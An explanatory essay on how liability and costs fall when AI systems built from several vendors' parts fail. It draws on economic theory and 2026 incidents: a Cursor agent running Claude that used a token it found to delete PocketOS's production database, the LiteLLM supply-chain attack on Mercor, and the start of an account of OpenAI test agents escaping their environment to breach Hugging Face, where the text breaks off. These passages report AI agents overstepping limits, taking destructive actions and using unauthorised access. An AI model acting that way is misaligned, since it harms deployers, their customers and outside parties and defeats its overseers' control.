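# Who pays when AI systems built from several vendors' parts fail

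## How several firms build one AI system, and when a loss becomes external

Most commercial AI products combine parts from several companies. One company trains the underlying model, another writes the software that connects it to tools and data, others supply hosting, databases or payment systems, and a business with its own customers uses the result. When the combination fails, the loss can fall on any of these companies or on people who have never dealt with them. A company that bears the loss has more reason to spend money on preventing the next failure than one that escapes it.

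### One request through the stack

An online furniture shop, for example, might use an AI agent to handle returns. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which the model proposes a step, software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use. It rents the model from a model provider, a firm that trains an AI model and sells access to it or releases it. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer".) The shop licenses an orchestration layer from another company. This is software that connects models to tools, data and other models and determines what runs next. A hosting company stores the order records, and refunds go through a payment company's interface. Both companies are infrastructure vendors, firms whose hosting, database or interface an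 AI system acts on.

A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The orchestration layer adds the shop's returns policy and a list of available tools to the message, then sends everything to the model provider's servers. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The orchestration layer turns this into a database query, using a credential the shop issued, and passes the record back to the model. The model then outputs an instruction to refund $400. The orchestration layer compares the amount with the shop's limit, calls the payment interface and sends the customer a confirmation. Five companies' systems have now handled the complaint, and each company keeps logs of its own part.

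The shop has contracts with the vendors whose systems handled the request, but the customer has a contract only with the shop. If a flaw in the orchestration layer causes the agent to leak the customer's address, the customer is a third party to that layer's vendor, meaning someone harmed who has no contract with the firm that could have prevented the harm. A stranger whose card the agent charges by mistake has no contract even with the shop.

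### Failures that arise between the parts

A composition failure arises from how parts interact, even when each part works as its maker described. The fullest recent catalogue of such failures is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. It concludes that "individually safe agents do not necessarily compose into a safe system".

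One failure mode is miscommunication at a handoff between organisations. Two agents exchange a correctly formatted message with a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised", but their organisations define the term differently. The message passes every format check, so neither side's software raises an error, and each agent acts on its own reading. A common message format does not fix this, because the disagreement is about what the fields mean.

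Another example is the unsanctioned transaction. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then a few days into the negotiation realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent accepts what looks like a valid order, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues blame an error in how the buyer set up its access system, so a strict reader could call this an ordinary bug, and the distinction is often hard to draw. The access system stored the right limit and the agent followed the one it had read, but nothing made the agent check again before committing.

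Errors can also cascade when one agent accepts another's wrong output as its input. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Adding a second vendor's model as a checker may help less than a buyer would hope. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

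These findings may not fully apply to the furniture shop. Reid and colleagues study failures between agents, and they count a deployer and its model vendor as jointly deploying a single agent, so much of what can go wrong at the returns desk is outside their scope. Companies they talked to in mid-2026 also indicated that few organisations yet connect several agents on purpose. But the mechanism does not need an agent on both sides. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer of a system, such as its data, model or tools, and spreads to the others. For example, a poisoned document can lead to an action. A system with one agent and four suppliers has many places where such a failure could start and spread.

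### External costs and how they come back

An external cost, or externality, is a loss that falls on someone other than those whose choices caused it. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' property. The owner considers the cost of fuel and wages but not the damage from the smoke, and so produces too much smoke. Internalizing the cost means shifting it back to those who could have prevented it, so that they weigh it in their decisions. A loss can be external to one company and internal to another. If a flaw in the orchestration vendor's part makes the shop lose a week's orders, the shop bears the loss except for whatever it can make the vendor pay.

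A contract is the most direct way to make the vendor pay. The shop can ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from specified claims, and the vendor can respond with a liability cap, a clause that limits what the shop can recover. Neither term helps people who didn't sign the contract. Reputation can work without a contract, since a vendor whose products keep failing should lose customers. But customers first have to learn whose part failed, and after a composition failure the vendors themselves may disagree about that.

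Liability, the legal duty to pay damages, extends to strangers, provided the victim can trace the harm, prove the case and find a defendant with money. Insurance turns a possible judgment years away into a premium due now, and an insurer that can observe precautions can charge careful firms less. Regulation requires certain precautions before harm occurs, regardless of who would have borne the loss. It relies on officials knowing which precautions are worth requiring, which is hard when the danger lies in an interaction that nobody has tested.

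### Bargains, accidents and firms that cannot pay

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain cheaply will arrive at efficient precautions whatever the law provides. He imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's fields, where a third steer destroys a further $3 of crops a year. If the rancher must pay for damage, the third steer costs an extra $3 to keep. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three to two, so keeping the steer means giving up that $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs, so the legal rule changes who pays but not the size of the herd. Medema (2020) states the core of this as a theorem: rational parties who can transact at no cost will allocate resources efficiently however the law first distributes the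 rights. (For them to reach the same allocation under every rule requires further assumptions, including that limited wealth does not hold down what people would pay.) Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write the contract and check that it is kept, and once those costs exceed the gain, the legal rule decides the outcome. The shop and its vendors already have contracts and could bargain over safety, but the stranger whose card was wrongly charged could not have negotiated with anybody.

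Accident law deals with such strangers. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at least expense. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and avoiding them, spreading risk, and running the legal system. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the incentive in algebra. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society does best where x + p(x)h is smallest. Under strict liability the injurer pays for every accident it causes, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it picks the best x out of self-interest. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. If courts set due care at the best x, the injurer spends exactly that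 much, because spending less would make it liable for the whole harm and spending more would gain it nothing.

Shavell also points out that the idea of the cheapest cost avoider assumes either party, acting alone, could do enough to prevent the accident. That assumption may not hold for composition failures. The payment company could add a confirmation step and the orchestration vendor could recheck permissions before each call, but each safeguard may be useless unless the other firm's software responds to it properly. In Shavell's fuller model, the risk depends on the care of both injurer and victim, and several liability rules still lead both to act efficiently. Courts then need to know how both parties' care together affects the risk. When software changes every few weeks, that is hard for the engineers to know and even harder for a judge.

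All of this assumes that the liable party can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe, and the threat of damages then deters it less than it should. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Suppose an orchestration start-up has $2 million, and its software has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $20,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100,000 a year would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the start-up five times its expected loss.

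Such firms also have less reason to insure. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards $70,000 of liability that the party would never have paid without insurance. Insurance also does not always restore the incentive to take care, because insurers cannot reward precautions they cannot observe. Shavell (2005) analysed a direct remedy, a legal requirement to hold minimum assets or liability insurance. A firm can be in this position without being poor. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that the law can also limit what a party pays, through the limited liability of companies or caps on damages. A liability cap in a vendor's contract has much the same effect on the vendor's incentive to avoid harming the customer who signed it.

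### A test that nobody buys

Suppose the shop, the orchestration vendor and the model provider could run a joint test before launch. They would connect the real components to a copy of the order database and inject faults such as delayed replies, contradictory tool results and a permission that changes halfway through a task. The test would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, which would otherwise be divided as follows.

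| Who would bear the loss | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|
| Deployer | 25 |
| Orchestration vendor | 15 |
| Model provider | 10 |
| Third parties | 50 |
| Total | 100 |

If the test costs 40, no firm will buy it alone, because the largest single stake is the deployer's 25. Together the three firms would save 50, so buying it jointly would leave them 10 better off. They could split the bill in proportion to their stakes, at 20, 12 and 8, and each would gain. Coase's bargaining can solve this kind of coordination problem inside the stack, but it can also fail. If the firms spend more than 10 on lawyers and engineers to arrange the deal, they end up worse off than without it. The model provider might also hold out, hoping that the other two will cover the full 40, which is exactly what the test is worth to them. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* makes the general point that strategic behaviour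 can block an agreement even when the gains exceed the costs of reaching it.

If the test costs 60, the three firms would lose 10 by buying it, while society would gain 40. The difference is the loss of 50 that falls on third parties, who have no say in the decision and probably do not know that they have a stake in it. Better cooperation among the vendors would not solve this problem, because the harm falls outside the stack. Either the firms have to bear some of the outside loss, or a regulator has to require the test.

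Placing all of the third-party loss on one firm could in principle deal with both problems. If the deployer bore that 50 as well as its own 25, it would have 75 at stake, enough to justify paying for even the test that costs 60 without help from the other firms. It would need enough money to pay such claims, or the added liability would give it little extra reason to test. It would also need the other firms' cooperation, since Reid and colleagues find that no single participant can evaluate the whole of a system that spans several organisations. A firm can test with stand-ins for the others' components, but the results depend on how well it guesses the way the real ones behave.

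The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers, an assumption that formal models of safety investment relax, along with many others. In a real stack, no firm is likely to know its own share precisely, and the figure for third parties may be unknown until the system fails.

### What to ask after an incident

Actual incidents provide rougher evidence, and four questions help in reading it. The first is who lost, counting people outside the contracts as well as the companies that issued statements. The second is who paid, which may be someone else or nobody. The third is how long it took to find the cause. Reid and colleagues describe how tracing can fail at the boundary between organisations, where each has logs of its own agents and no way to join them to the other side's. Until someone joins them, there is little basis for charging anyone for the loss. The fourth is who funded the fix,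 whether the firm whose part needed changing, the customer who had been hurt, or an outsider who needed the software to work.

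## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a company's data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its developers were writing code with Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, which they had set to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting firm Railway. So Anthropic was the model provider, Anysphere supplied the orchestration layer, Railway was the infrastructure vendor and PocketOS was the deployer.

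### The deletion and the recovery

Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it searched for another credential, found a token for Railway's programming interface (API) in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command, volumeDelete. A volume is a unit of disk storage at Railway, and this one held PocketOS's live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation. The backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

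The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. When customers came to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). The 30 hours that some reports give as the length of the outage is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when the post went up. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, but the recent bookings stayed missing until the recovery, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

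Crane's account puts the deletion on Friday 24 April 2026, as does the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026). In a post on 25 April, Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident. Cybersecurity News, in an article that the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026", but the 25th was a Saturday.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the central facts. An agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and Railway's interface carried out the request at once. Crane is the source for the earlier events inside PocketOS (the staging task, the credential mismatch and the file where the token was stored) and for what the rental firms went through.

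The evidence for why the agent deleted the data is weaker still. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a text, which headlines called a confession, stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from its training and the conversation, and an angry question invites an apology. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes this point, and Futurism calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it leans so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. A wrong guess is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside has confirmed it.

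### Where the chain could have broken

The agent took a destructive step that nobody had asked for. Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings and argues that these failed along with Cursor's own. However, one rule that the agent quoted back barred destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Its wording did not cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, although its intent did. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the software receiving a command has to enforce the limits. Cursor could also have enforced a limit, since its documentation, according to Crane, advertised guardrails that can stop commands which would destroy a production environment. If Cursor had held this command until a person approved it, the database would probably have survived, though Crane does not say whether PocketOS had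 required such approvals.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, says that every Railway token had full powers and that Railway gave no warning that this one could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious and that the easiest path gave the broadest access. They disagree partly because Railway's restrictions limited where a token worked, while Crane wanted limits on what it could do. A token restricted to staging should have failed against the live database, but one restricted to the live project, where a company would normally manage its domains, might still have been able to delete the volume.

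A customer who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Crane says PocketOS alerted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough to stop the deletion.

A copy of Railway's documentation from February 2026, two months before the incident, lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" under "Caveats". A customer, tlonny, had also raised the problem on Railway's forum before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping a production volume and losing the backups too. PocketOS could have reduced its loss from three months of records to a day's by keeping a daily copy with another company.

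PocketOS also left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Information Age reported that when people on X complained that the company had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That fairly describes the intent, but an agent can use anything it can read on a developer's machine.

Any one of these changes might have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. Shavell worried that care by the "cheapest cost avoider" may not be enough by itself, but here it plausibly would have been. Railway looks like the strongest candidate for that role in the deletion, since it had already built the 48-hour delay and a single change would protect every customer. PocketOS's precautions would also have been cheap, but they would have protected only PocketOS and its customers. When any of several safeguards would be sufficient, each firm can leave the job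 to another. PocketOS relied on Railway's backups, while Railway relied on whoever called its interface to know what they were deleting, which is reasonable to assume of an engineer's script but not of an agent.

Whether this was a composition failure depends partly on the definition. Railway's interface worked as its documentation described, and the token had the access its type allowed. The agent did not do what its user wanted, so one part of the system did fail. But the same mistake would have been an annoyance on a host that delayed the deletion.

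### Who carried the cost

PocketOS and the rental firms bore nearly all of the losses. PocketOS lost days of work and had to repair its accounts, because Stripe, the payment company, was still billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database. The rental firms did emergency work by hand on a Saturday. They had contracts with PocketOS but not with Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic, which makes them third parties to all three vendors. Their own customers were one step further removed. Nobody has published a figure for any of these losses, or reported that anyone compensated the rental firms.

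Railway restored the data, apparently without charging for it, and paid its own engineers to change the interface. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Crane agreed, saying that Cooper acted the moment he found out. Crane's statement is hard to reconcile with his original post, in which he quoted a dismayed public reply from Cooper to the first alert on Friday and then complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. Either way, most of the two days was spent waiting for the right person to act. If Crane had reached that person on Friday afternoon, the rental firms might have had their bookings back before they opened on Saturday.

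Cursor and Anthropic seem to have borne no direct cost, since there is no public sign that either paid anything. ABC News asked both for comment, and Live Science was waiting for a reply from Anthropic when it published. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company about its own part in the deletion.

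Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but no claim appears to have followed. The data was recovered a day later, which removed the largest part of the damage. The rest was two days of disruption spread over many small businesses, and a claim for it would have had to overcome the vendors' liability terms. An insurer might also have asked whether a policy covers an agent that used a valid credential.

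### What publicity achieved

With no lawsuit and no known payment, the main pressure on the vendors was to protect their reputations, and Railway seems to have responded quickly. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by 29 April. Abdelwahab announced in an article on 28 April that deletions through the programming interface now had the same 48-hour delay as those through the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product update from 1 May, states that the company made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database. On Railway's forum, a customer, sungkhum, linked to Crane's post in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and asked what the company would do about it. A reply confirmed the new grace period.

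A less publicised case on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, went differently. A customer found two volumes attached to the same database, tried to fix the conflict, and deleted the wrong one with the same volumeDelete command. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway had any copy from before the deletion. An employee replied that the command deletes data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread shows no recovery, and Railway's software later marked it "solved" for inactivity. Around February, davidmreed had lost a volume to a faulty run of an automated set-up tool and got a similar answer (*Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*).

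So Railway's staff knew about the gap between the dashboard and the interface before PocketOS lost its data, and could explain it to a customer in two paragraphs. As long as losses came up only in support threads, Railway didn't bear them, and it only had to write one reply to a customer who had lost everything.

The two cases differ even more over recovery. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. If that was already true on 13 April, Railway may have held a copy of antjanlaban's data when its employee wrote that the deletion was permanent. The employee's reply does not mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether anyone checked them. Railway may have intended them only for hardware failures, not for customers who delete things by mistake. In that case, Railway did PocketOS a favour because of Crane's audience, and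 other customers could not count on the same treatment.

The comparison is limited as evidence for the power of publicity. A person made the mistake on 13 April and an agent made it on the 24th, and accidents caused by agents worry a hosting company more because agents issue commands faster and in greater numbers. Railway had a particular reason to care because it had promoted a new service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. Cooper also told ABC News that the improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development, so publicity may have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Still, Railway's own statement about why it shipped the delay makes it hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

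The fix also took little work, because Railway only had to extend a feature it already had. Railway did less about Crane's other demands. Abdelwahab promised that it would reconsider how it presents the choices for token scope. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups, but in August 2026 its documentation still told customers that wiping a volume, which Railway treats as separate from deleting it, deletes all of its backups. After a customer accidentally replaced a volume on 7 May, the answer in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) offered the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but not for a wiped one. Later that month a customer lost data to a destructive command inside the database itself, which an agent with a database password could also issue, and Railway's automated reply in *Data Loss* (2026) was that it does not provide recovery in such cases.

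Bad publicity also does not reliably fall on the firm that could fix the problem. Of the three headlines in the AI Incident Database's entry, two name Claude and none names Railway, yet Railway was the vendor that publicly changed its product. ABC News described Cursor as Railway's code editor, so some of its readers probably blamed the wrong company for the agent. PocketOS did not punish its vendors by leaving, either. After the recovery, Crane praised Railway's tools and offered to help improve them, and told ABC News that PocketOS would keep using AI every day.

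## LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026: a compromised connector library exposes workers' data

PocketOS had chosen its vendors and agreed to their terms. A month earlier, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, had lost workers' records in an attack that began in a security scanner that one of Mercor's suppliers used.

BerriAI, the supplier in the middle, is a start-up that maintains LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that lets an application send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. Developers can therefore change model providers without rewriting the application. LiteLLM is part of the orchestration layer in many AI products, and TechInformed put its downloads at nearly 95 million a month in spring 2026. It is attractive to thieves because it needs access keys to the many paid services it calls on a company's behalf.

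### From a scanner to Mercor's files

On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, Aqua Security's popular scanner for known software flaws. BerriAI's build system, which assembles and publishes each LiteLLM release, installed Trivy automatically. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), this let the attackers steal the credentials that BerriAI used to publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM there, which collected credentials from the machines that installed them, including some that belonged to Mercor.

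An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, but it was unclear how the gang had obtained it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Researchers at the security firm Wiz thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. Mercor confirmed at the end of March that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, and in June that the incident had affected some contractors' personal information.

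Accounts also differ on the date. In *Security Townhall Updates*, BerriAI's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), put the first malicious upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives 27 March, but that was the day TeamPCP's campaign reached another company, Telnyx. Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk, who used PyPI data to count 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

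Dholakia and Jaff listed three weaknesses in BerriAI's own set-up. Every step of the build shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing, and the build did not "pin" Trivy, meaning fix the exact version it would accept. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had also not pinned it tightly enough to keep the malicious versions out. A company could therefore install a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because an agent framework it used might fetch the newest copy, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned. Pinning takes a line of text, but someone then has to keep updating the pinned version or the product will miss security fixes.

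An attacker had sabotaged Trivy, so this was not strictly a composition failure. But the theft spread because of how the parts fitted together, with each team accepting whatever the team upstream had just released. Aqua, BerriAI and Mercor could each have stopped the spread. BerriAI was probably the cheapest cost avoider for the LiteLLM stage, because a few changes to its build system would have protected thousands of companies.

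### How many organisations and people

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same package many times. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack, containing 433,909 files. The firm tied 118,829 records to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar total but stressed that exposure does not prove that anyone broke in, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. Many of the other files carry no company name, so some organisations may have lost credentials without knowing it. Those organisations can't sue anyone and may not know which passwords to change.

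Australian police have published the only broad estimate of the cost. They believe TeamPCP's whole campaign, which went well beyond LiteLLM, hit more than 1,000 organisations and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in remediation costs (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026). Much of that was presumably spent on staff time at companies that had to find and replace every credential the malware could have read.

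The number of people whose data was exposed is harder to establish. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts as contractors, and keeps records such as their interview recordings and tax details. One of the first lawsuits alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people (ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*). Mercor says that of nearly five million experts, "only a very limited subset had sensitive information affected", and that it found no evidence of fraud (teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). Both could be true, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

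The volume of data is even less certain. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, lists 211 gigabytes of candidate records, about three terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These figures match what Lapsus$ claimed to hold when it was trying to sell the data and so had a reason to exaggerate.

Mercor also gave contractors a confusing account of whose product had failed. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent on 25 June with an offer of free credit monitoring, describes LiteLLM as a "widely used code scanning tool", which is what Trivy is.

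### Who sued, and whom

Plaintiffs filed the first class actions in federal court on 1 April, a day after Mercor confirmed the breach. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Contractors brought most of the known cases in the Northern District of California, and their claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract, breach of privacy and unjust enrichment (SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*). Lisa Gill, the plaintiff behind the figure of 40,000, alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, require a second login step or watch for suspicious activity. Hausfeld's case, filed on 21 April, adds a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates background checks. Several plaintiffs also make complaints that do not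 depend on the breach, about how Mercor monitored contractors' computers and used their recorded interviews.

These suits mostly blame Mercor, understandably, since the contractors gave their records to Mercor and not to its suppliers. In Texas, the amended complaint of 5 April in *White and Beltran v. Mercor* also names BerriAI, Delve Technologies and ten unidentified AI companies that allegedly received contractors' data, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Delve helped companies obtain certificates under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two security standards that business customers often expect vendors to meet. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before clients had provided any evidence. BerriAI got its certificates through Delve and displayed them, so on the plaintiffs' theory Delve's false assurance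 helped bring unsafe software into Mercor's systems.

To win on that theory, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that an honest audit would have found the weaknesses in BerriAI's build system. That is plausible, since auditors ask how a company stores its passwords, but an honest auditor could also have approved a build system that used an unpinned scanner. The plaintiffs would also need evidence that Mercor relied on the certificates. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and developers often install free libraries without looking at a certificate. Aqua is not among the defendants that ComplianceHub.Wiki lists, although the chain of thefts ran through its scanner.

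All of these claims remain allegations. Mercor told the *Journal* that "we strongly dispute the speculative claims in these lawsuits" and that it complies with all relevant laws. After the breach, BerriAI dropped Delve and had its controls certified again through a competitor, Vanta, with an independent auditor. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* describes that process as complete. The Texas plaintiffs treat the switch as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. But even if they had been adequate, BerriAI would have had to replace them once customers stopped believing them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a settlement or a ruling on who was at fault.

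Mercor may be able to keep many of the claims out of court. Its agreement with contractors sends disputes to private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting people to bring such cases. If judges enforce that clause, a class action could split into individual claims, each worth little compared with the cost of bringing it. The contractors signed no such agreement with BerriAI or Delve, so suing those companies might keep part of the dispute in court.

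Even a successful class action might not cost Mercor much. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a Cornerstone Research survey which found that data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 typically came to between $1 and $5 per class member. At that rate, a settlement for 40,000 people would total $40,000 to $200,000. The figure could be far higher for Mercor, because identity documents and facial recordings are more sensitive than the data in most breaches. But even a settlement fifty times the top of that range would be $10 million, and Mercor raised $350 million in October 2025.

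The thieves are also unlikely to compensate the victims. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Even if courts convict them, they almost certainly won't have the money, since few people in their twenties could pay even a small part of a bill that runs to hundreds of millions.

### Who lost business

Meta acted much faster than any court, suspending its work with Mercor by 4 April, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated (The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026)). AI developers had their own reason to worry, since Mercor's files could reveal how they train their models. Meta later ended the relationship and said it had decided to do so in its security review after the incident.

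That gave Mercor a strong reason to protect its data better, and it deserved some of the blame because it decided how much to collect and which systems could reach it. Still, the loss did not ruin the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor was telling investors in July that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. The talks were at an early stage, and demand for training data was growing quickly enough to hide a large loss. Mercor might have been worth more with Meta as a customer.

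The companies further up the supply chain bore much less of the cost. BerriAI paused releases for several days, brought in Google's Mandiant unit and another security firm, replaced its credentials and rebuilt its release system. These were significant costs for a start-up, and the Texas lawsuit may add to them. But there was no visible exodus of users. In October the security firm Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 100 million a month, slightly above the spring figure. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the figure is only a rough guide to whether users stayed, and BerriAI's revenue could have moved differently.

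The March attack also did not affect some of the users BerriAI had most reason to keep. Customers of its hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, were safe, as were users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package whose components were fixed to specific versions. Users who downloaded the free library directly carried the risk. They had no payments to withhold, open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and EU law exempts some free software from liability.

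Delve lost BerriAI as a client and became a defendant. There is no public sign that anyone sued Aqua over the LiteLLM thefts or stopped using Trivy because of them. Aqua may have lost business that nobody reported, but most of the publicity was about LiteLLM and Mercor.

An earlier breach suggests that paying for a connector does not remove the danger. In 2025 attackers got into the development platform of Salesloft, which sells an AI chat product called Drift, and stole the access tokens that linked Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and elsewhere. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers (McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*). The commonly cited count is more than 700 exposed organisations. As with LiteLLM, one vendor's lapse left many companies to replace credentials and warn the people they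 dealt with. The people named in those companies' sales and support records could not threaten to cancel or try to recover money under a contract, as Drift's customers could.

### The second compromise

On 21 October 2026, seven months after the first attack, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM. This second attack provides a rough test of BerriAI's incentives. On 27 May, two months after the first attack, someone at the company had accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the keys that needed revoking, but never revoked that one (Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). In October the attacker used it to obtain an access token that gave control over all of the company's code.

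The company had also relaxed a check on new releases that same week to publish more often. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office, but the company was temporarily letting any two engineers start and approve one. Wang points out that the attacker had enough access to remove the check anyway, so relaxing it may have made little difference. Revoking the key in May would have blocked this route and taken very little effort. It is hard to tell from one lapse whether BerriAI spent too little on security or had a decent system and made a mistake. But even after the March attack, it lacked the incentive or the staff to make sure that somebody finished a simple job.

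Users again bore the main cost. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and within hours someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Criminals do this to run AI services at the account holders' expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

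The October version stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes, more than twice as long as the March versions, but had almost the same number of downloads. Some developers may have become more careful since March, pinning versions or waiting before they update, although Hnyk and Wiz may have counted downloads differently.

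## Hugging Face, July 2026: OpenAI's agents breach an outside company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, so it was both model provider and deployer. Unlike LiteLLM's users, who had installed the software that harmed them, Hugging Face had no part in the test and was almost a pure third party. OpenAI was one of its customers, but that gave Hugging Face no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

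### A week without a culprit

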